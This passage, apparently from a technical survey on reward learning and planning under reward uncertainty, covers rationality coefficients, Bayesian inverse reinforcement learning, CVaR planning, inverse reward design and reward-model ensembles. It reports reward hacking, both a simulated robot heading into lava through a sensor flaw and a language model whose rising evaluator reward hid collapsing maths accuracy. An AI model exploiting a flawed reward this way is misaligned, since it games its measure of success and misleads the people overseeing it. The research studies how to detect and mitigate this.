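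$$\hat R=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,R.$$

Villin and colleagues make the same point and note that more demonstrations don't remove the error. In their setting, which has no separate feasibility term, the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error.

Now suppose the planner maximises $\hat R(\tau)+\lambda\log p(c\mid\tau)$, where an engineer has chosen the weight $\lambda$. Dividing by $\beta/\hat\beta$ doesn't change the best trajectory and gives

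$$R(\tau)+\lambda\,\frac{\hat\beta}{\beta}\,\log p(c\mid\tau).$$

If the learner assumes a rationality coefficient half the true value, people choose more consistently than its model predicts, so it overestimates the strength of their preferences. The planner then gives safety half its intended weight relative to those preferences.

For example, suppose each second saved is worth 0.1 in true reward and $\lambda$ is 60. A quick route saves 10 seconds, worth 1.0, but might cause a collision, while a slow route is safe. The quick route's penalty is $-60\ln(0.99)=0.60$ if the collision risk is 1% and 1.21 if it is 2%.

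| Assumed coefficient | Learned value of 10 seconds | Choice at 1% risk | Choice at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 2.0 | Quick | Quick |
| Correct | 1.0 | Quick | Slow |
| Twice the true value | 0.5 | Slow | Slow |

The robot will be reckless if it assumes a risk-aversion coefficient that is too low, and overcautious if the coefficient is too high. Either way, it would still rank equally safe routes perfectly, so tests that involve no risk would not reveal the problem.

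A planner that uses the log of the fitted prior directly doesn't have to assume a coefficient, but it still gives safety less weight when the demonstrators are more consistent, as in the pan example.

One solution is to define the safety penalty in terms of something people also weigh in their choices, such as time. A wrong coefficient multiplies all the learned weights by the same factor, so the ratios between them remain correct. Instead of setting $\lambda$ to 60, the engineer could set it to the learned value of 600 seconds. A 2% risk would then be as bad as losing about 12 seconds, whichever coefficient the learner assumed, and the robot would take the slow route in all three cases.

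This solution works only if the coefficient is the same in every situation. Suppose people choose four times as reliably when a spill is at stake as when noise is at stake, and each choice involves only one of the two. A learner with a single coefficient will overstate the importance of spills relative to noise by a factor of four. This error changes the relative weights rather than only their scale, so it can change the ranking of routes even when all of them are safe.

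### Richer models of people

Some recent work therefore allows the coefficient to vary. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people pay more attention to some features than to others. It fits one set of coefficients to the initial demonstrations and another to extra demonstrations the robot requests, but assumes the same underlying reward for both. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the coefficient for the particular responses people are judging. Earlier methods used one value for everybody or varied it with the difficulty of the whole task.

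People can also change during the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer a reward from someone who is still learning the task, whereas most earlier methods assume the person's policy is fixed. If a beginner spills tea on the first ten trips but not on the next ten, a method that treats all 20 alike will underestimate how much they mind spills.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, replace the numerical reward with a short computer program that describes what the person was trying to do. For example, the program might require a robot to put the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. The method works as follows:

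1. A model trained on images and text watches one to three demonstrations and proposes several programs.
2. A robot planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that had been the person's aim.
3. The model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the process repeats.
4. In a new scene, the robot plans from the best program instead of copying the recorded movements.

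The scoring allows for people who choose an inefficient sequence of steps or carry out a good sequence clumsily. The programs also state goals and constraints separately, so the robot can apply the same constraint to different objects. In tests with substantially new layouts and objects, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than the comparison methods' after one demonstration and 28 points higher after three. The comparison methods also used models to write plans, but they didn't use a planner to check how rational the demonstrations would have been.

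Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to this approach. It assumes that people act fairly sensibly, and it relies on the model's estimate of which aims are plausible. That estimate is a normative assumption. It probably rules out the person who secretly wants to spill the tea, but it could also miss an unusual aim that somebody really has.

### Telling misspecification from over-optimisation

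A wrong model of people can make over-optimisation worse. If the assumed rationality coefficient is half the true one, the learned reward is twice as large as it should be, which has the same effect as halving the planner's temperature. In the earlier mug example, halving the temperature once made the hour-long carry almost certain. An engineer may therefore be optimising much more strongly than they realise.

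The two failures can also look the same as the robot searches harder. Suppose the robot should ideally take 2 seconds longer than people usually do to carry a mug, but the learned reward is highest at 6 seconds longer, either because it was learned from too few comparisons or because people who judge carries on video overrate slow, careful movement. In both cases, the robot takes the usual time with no search, 3 seconds longer with gentle search, and 6 seconds longer with hard search. If both problems are present, the two 4-second errors add up, and the learned reward is highest at 10 seconds longer.

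The table shows how far the robot is from the ideal, in seconds. "More data" means enough new comparisons of the planner's own carries to remove the error due to lack of data.

| Cause of the error | Data | No search | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Original | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Too few comparisons | More | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Biased judgments | Original | 2 | 1 | 4 |
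| Biased judgments | More | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both | Original | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Both | More | 2 | 1 | 4 |

With the original data, gentle search helps and hard search does harm under either cause alone, so a curve of true performance against search strength can't show which one is responsible. Gentle search limits the harm from biased judgments but doesn't correct them.

To tell whether errors come from too little data or from a wrong model of people's judgments, we can collect more judgments of the planner's own behaviour. The people, the questions and how hard the planner searches should stay the same. Any error that disappears was due to lack of data. If the remaining error levels off, we can change how we learn from people, for example by using tasks with known rewards or letting judges taste the tea instead of watching a video. If performance then improves, the original model of their judgments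 was probably wrong.

Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiments include parts of this test. With synthetic labels, new comparisons improved the results, which shows that much of the loss came from missing data. With human labels, the calibration check worked better when it used a second person's rankings. This suggests that some of the problem came from the first person's judgments.

The test needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the model being tested. In a simulator, the researchers can use the true reward. In a kitchen, they could agree with people in advance to measure the tea's temperature and the amount spilled.

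## Planning with uncertainty about the reward

Most of the planners described so far use one learned reward, even when several fit the demonstrations. A planner can instead keep a probability for each possible reward and look for a plan that does well given all of them. This matters most in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where rewards that predict the same recorded behaviour can assign very different values to the same plan.

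### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions instead of trajectories. Each action of the expert then counts as evidence about the reward. They assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational, which gives the probability $p(a\mid s,R)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the reward is $R$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over rewards after observing the actions $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

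$$p(R\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(R)\prod_{i=1}^k p(a_i\mid s_i,R).$$

In one example, an expert keeps returning to one state. From there, the expert's usual action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The expert could be seeking a reward in any of the three states, so a single estimate of the reward would hide most of our uncertainty about it.

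The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it by a random walk. At each step they change the reward slightly and accept or reject the change by comparing the posterior probabilities of the old and new rewards. They recompute the expert's best policy only when the change makes the old one suboptimal, which saves a lot of planning. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm finds the most probable reward under a particular prior, if the expert is optimal and we know the whole policy.

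### The mean reward and the most probable reward

If only expected reward matters, the planner doesn't need the whole posterior. Let $J(\pi,R)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. It is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so it is linear in $R$. Averaging over rewards therefore gives

$$\mathbb E_R\big[J(\pi,R)\big]=J\big(\pi,\mathbb E[R]\big).$$

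The best policy for the posterior mean reward is then the best policy on average over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this policy also minimises the expected loss compared with a planner that knows the true reward. An engineer can keep the same planner and replace the single learned reward with the posterior mean.

Planning for the most probable reward can give a very different result. Suppose people carried tea round a rug a few times, and three explanations remain. They may not mind the rug and have gone round it by chance, they may be afraid of staining it, or they may be afraid of tripping on it. The numbers are invented:

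| Possible reward | Posterior probability | Cross the rug | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rug doesn't matter | 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| Stains matter | 0.3 | −50 | 6 |
| Tripping matters | 0.3 | −50 | 6 |
| Posterior mean | | −26 | 6 |

A planner that uses the most probable reward crosses the rug, despite a 60% chance that this is a disaster. The best plan under both of the other rewards is to avoid the rug, but for different reasons, so the 60% is split between them and neither is the most probable. Ramachandran and Amir likewise warn that the most probable reward can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

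*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) still uses the posterior mean, scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning by averaging over plausible reward hypotheses.

### Why averaging is not caution

Suppose further demonstrations raise the probability that the rug doesn't matter to 0.95. Crossing now has a mean reward of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so a planner that uses the mean crosses the rug and accepts a 1 in 20 chance of a reward of −50. It would do the same if it knew for certain that crossing was worth 7, because the mean doesn't reflect how uncertain the reward is.

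This is the right choice if the posterior is accurate and only the average reward matters. But an engineer may not trust the posterior that much, or may be unable to accept one disaster in exchange for many small gains.

The most cautious common rule is to maximise the worst case over the possible rewards. Under this rule the agent goes round, since −50 is worse than 6, but it would still go round if the chance of disaster were one in a million. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

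They propose a compromise that uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Their planner maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_R\big[J(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\big[J(\pi,R)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, which counts only the tail, to 1, which counts only the mean. For crossing the rug, the average over the worst 5% is −50, so the planner crosses only if $\lambda$ is above 0.98. Over the worst 20%, which includes some good outcomes, the average is −5, and the threshold falls to 0.92. The tail here is a tail of possible rewards. $J$ already averages over chance events, so this objective gives no extra protection against bad luck.

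A standard linear program finds the best policy when the number of states is finite and the dynamics are known. Brown and colleagues tested it on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving a part alone was cheap on average, but the cost had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled rewards, the planner that considered only the mean never replaced anything. The planner that considered only the worst 1% always replaced parts in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before it. Planners that weighed both gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the tail. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous problems with unknown dynamics, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the user choose between expected return and CVaR.

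### Worst compared with what?

Adding the same number to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the best plan for a single reward, but it can change which plan has the best worst case across several. In the rug example, we can subtract 100 from both plans under the reward for which the rug doesn't matter. Crossing still scores 4 points higher under that reward, but the worst case is now −90 for crossing and −94 for going round, so the planner crosses. The mean rewards both fall by 95, so their difference stays the same.

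*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out this problem and suggests measuring every reward relative to a reference. If going round is the reference, it scores 0 under every reward, while crossing scores 4 or −56. The worst-case planner then goes round, no matter what constant we add to a reward.

One of the references they tried was the logarithm of the normalising constant in maximum-entropy IRL, though the average behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests. Subtracting this logarithm from a trajectory's total reward gives the trajectory's log-probability. The planner then maximises the lowest log-probability that any sampled reward gives to a plan, much as the worst-case driving planner of Filos and colleagues did with its ensemble of densities.

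Brown and colleagues show how much the reference can matter. A demonstrator left a grid by walking only on white cells, and the robot had to leave from a corner where the shortest route crossed red ones. When the robot planned for the mean reward, it took the shortcut through red. When it considered only the worst 5% of rewards and measured its performance relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. When it instead used total reward without a reference, it cut through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and the detour used more of them.

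Brown and colleagues judged these policies by their returns across the same posterior the planner had used. The results therefore show how each objective affects the policy for a given posterior, but can't test whether the posterior was right. They also state that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

### A designer's reward as evidence

A designer can also write down a reward that omits something important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat such a *proxy reward* as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer had a particular environment in mind and chose the proxy because it led to good behaviour there.

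Let $\theta$ be the weights of the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ those of the proxy. A robot that plans with the proxy in the training environment $M$ produces average features $\tilde f$. With $\beta$ as the designer's rationality coefficient, the model assumes

$$p(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^\top\tilde f\big),$$

so designers are more likely to choose proxies whose behaviour earns a high true reward. Bayes' rule then gives

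$$p(\theta\mid\tilde\theta,M)\propto p(\theta)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,\theta^\top\tilde f)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written.

Suppose the training environment contains no lava. The lava feature is then zero whichever proxy the robot follows, so the weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $Z(\theta)$. The posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, even if the designer wrote down a weight of exactly zero, because no choice of weight would have changed the behaviour they saw.

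$Z(\theta)$ is hard to compute because it requires solving a planning problem for each possible proxy. One of the paper's approximations replaces $Z(\theta)$ with the normalising constant from maximum-entropy IRL. In effect, the robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from a person, and runs IRL on them.

### Lavaland

The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the targets. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true reward was highest when the robot reached a target quickly, kept off the grass and avoided lava.

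In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain. A robot that followed the proxy reward literally could go straight through lava if that was the shortest route. A robot using inverse reward design sampled reward weights from the posterior and planned for the worst of them at every step, so it went around the lava.

Another version imitated *reward hacking*, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its reward. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell during training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. Because the proxy could have used either sensor and produced the same behaviour in training, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The literal robot could head for the lava.

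In the hardest tests, the robot received no terrain labels, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The designer's intended rewards were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with nothing for lava. One proxy for these was a linear reward fitted to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. With this proxy, the robot using inverse reward design avoided lava about as well as in the simple version. The other proxy based its rewards on the output of a classifier trained to name the terrain, and both robots did worse with it. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, and the inference had to work with features that the classifier had distorted.

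Planning for the mean reward would have lost the benefit of the inference. If the prior is symmetric between positive and negative weights on lava, the mean weight is zero, and the robot walks through lava just as a robot that takes the stated reward literally does. Combining uncertainty about the weight with a cautious objective protects the robot.

A drawback of that combination is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, because the posterior for any new feature is the same as the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important for this reason.

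Asking can be worthwhile even for a planner that maximizes only the average reward. In the rug example with a 0.95 chance that the rug doesn't matter, crossing has an average reward of 7 and going round has a reward of 6. If asking lowers the reward by 1 and the answer is reliable, the robot crosses with probability 0.95 and goes round otherwise, for an average of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 5 = 8.8. Planning for the mean reward is optimal only if the robot can't learn more before it acts.

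### Rewards that the posterior leaves out

A Bayesian planner can be cautious only about rewards to which it gives some probability. The rewards in Lavaland were weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were amounts of red, green and blue light, probably no set of weights would represent the true reward well. The posterior would still sum to one over the rewards it covered, and the worst case among them could be far too mild.

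The model of the person can be wrong too. In the earlier example, a robot that misjudged people's beliefs about spills valued a spill at 50 seconds instead of 200. With enough demonstrations, even the worst 5% of its posterior lies close to 50, so the cautious planner is almost as wrong as the ordinary one.

An engineer could include people's beliefs about the risk in the posterior. The true explanation and the false one predict the same choices, so more of the same demonstrations wouldn't change their relative probabilities, and a cautious planner would allow for the figure of 200. But this works only if someone thinks of the mistake first. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, because its model of the designer assumes fairly simple errors. The researchers supplied the proxies in Lavaland themselves and left studies with human designers to future work.

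### Ensembles of reward models

Exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for large neural networks, so developers often train an ensemble of reward models instead. They use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for example, uses uncertainty from ensembles when training the policy.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these rules to control as inference. Conditioning on success favours plans with uncertain rewards, just as it favours random outcomes. If a plan's reward $R$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the temperature is $\alpha$, the plan scores $\mu+\sigma^2/2\alpha$. To get a cautious score, we let an imaginary opponent shift probability towards low rewards, at a price equal to $\alpha$ times the KL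 divergence. This turns the plus sign into a minus:

$$-\alpha\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-R/\alpha}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}.$$

Suppose one plan's reward has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, while another plan is certain to earn 4. At a temperature of 2, the uncertain plan scores 9 under conditioning, 5 under plain averaging and 1 under the cautious formula. The certain plan scores 4 under all three, so it ranks higher only under the cautious formula.

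With an ensemble, the cautious score approaches the average score at high temperatures and the lowest score as the temperature approaches zero. The variance penalty is exact for Gaussian rewards but approximate otherwise, and at low temperatures the penalized score can fall below the score of every model in the ensemble. The variance is also hard to estimate from few models. With five, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether the cautious formula improves a trained system.

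### Errors that reward models share

All these rules fail if the models make the same mistake. If every model learned from videos, where nobody could feel how hot the tea was, they may all overrate the hour-long carry. The average, the minimum and the variance penalty would then all favour a plan that delivers cold tea.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and an independent part $u$ of its own. Then

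$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

If the shared and independent parts of the error each have a variance of 1, a single model has an error variance of 2. Averaging four models reduces this to 1.25, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.01. The shared part doesn't affect how much the models disagree. No other calculation on the scores can reveal it either, because lowering a response's true quality by 1 and raising every model's error by 1 leaves all the scores the same.

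In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number could be somewhat higher, because they used another model as the reference for quality, and their theory shows that independent noise in such a reference looks like an error the models share.

Another test used school maths problems, where answers could be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five reward models got 12 problems right, so it still failed on most of the problems with a correct answer available. The single reward model that had looked best beforehand got 9, and no other way of combining the five clearly beat the plain average. Using all five raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single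 model. Only about 3% of the answers were right, which made selection unusually hard.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already found a similar pattern. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The starting model also mattered in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ensembles and Bayesian methods. Along with model size, it affected accuracy and calibration more than the other design choices did.

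An ensemble can fail completely under longer optimisation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve maths problems using the judgments of several evaluator models as its reward. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The ensemble made the reward curve smoother but didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy. The trained model had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

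Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, and another reward model may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They could check the maths answers directly, but open-ended prompts have no answer key.
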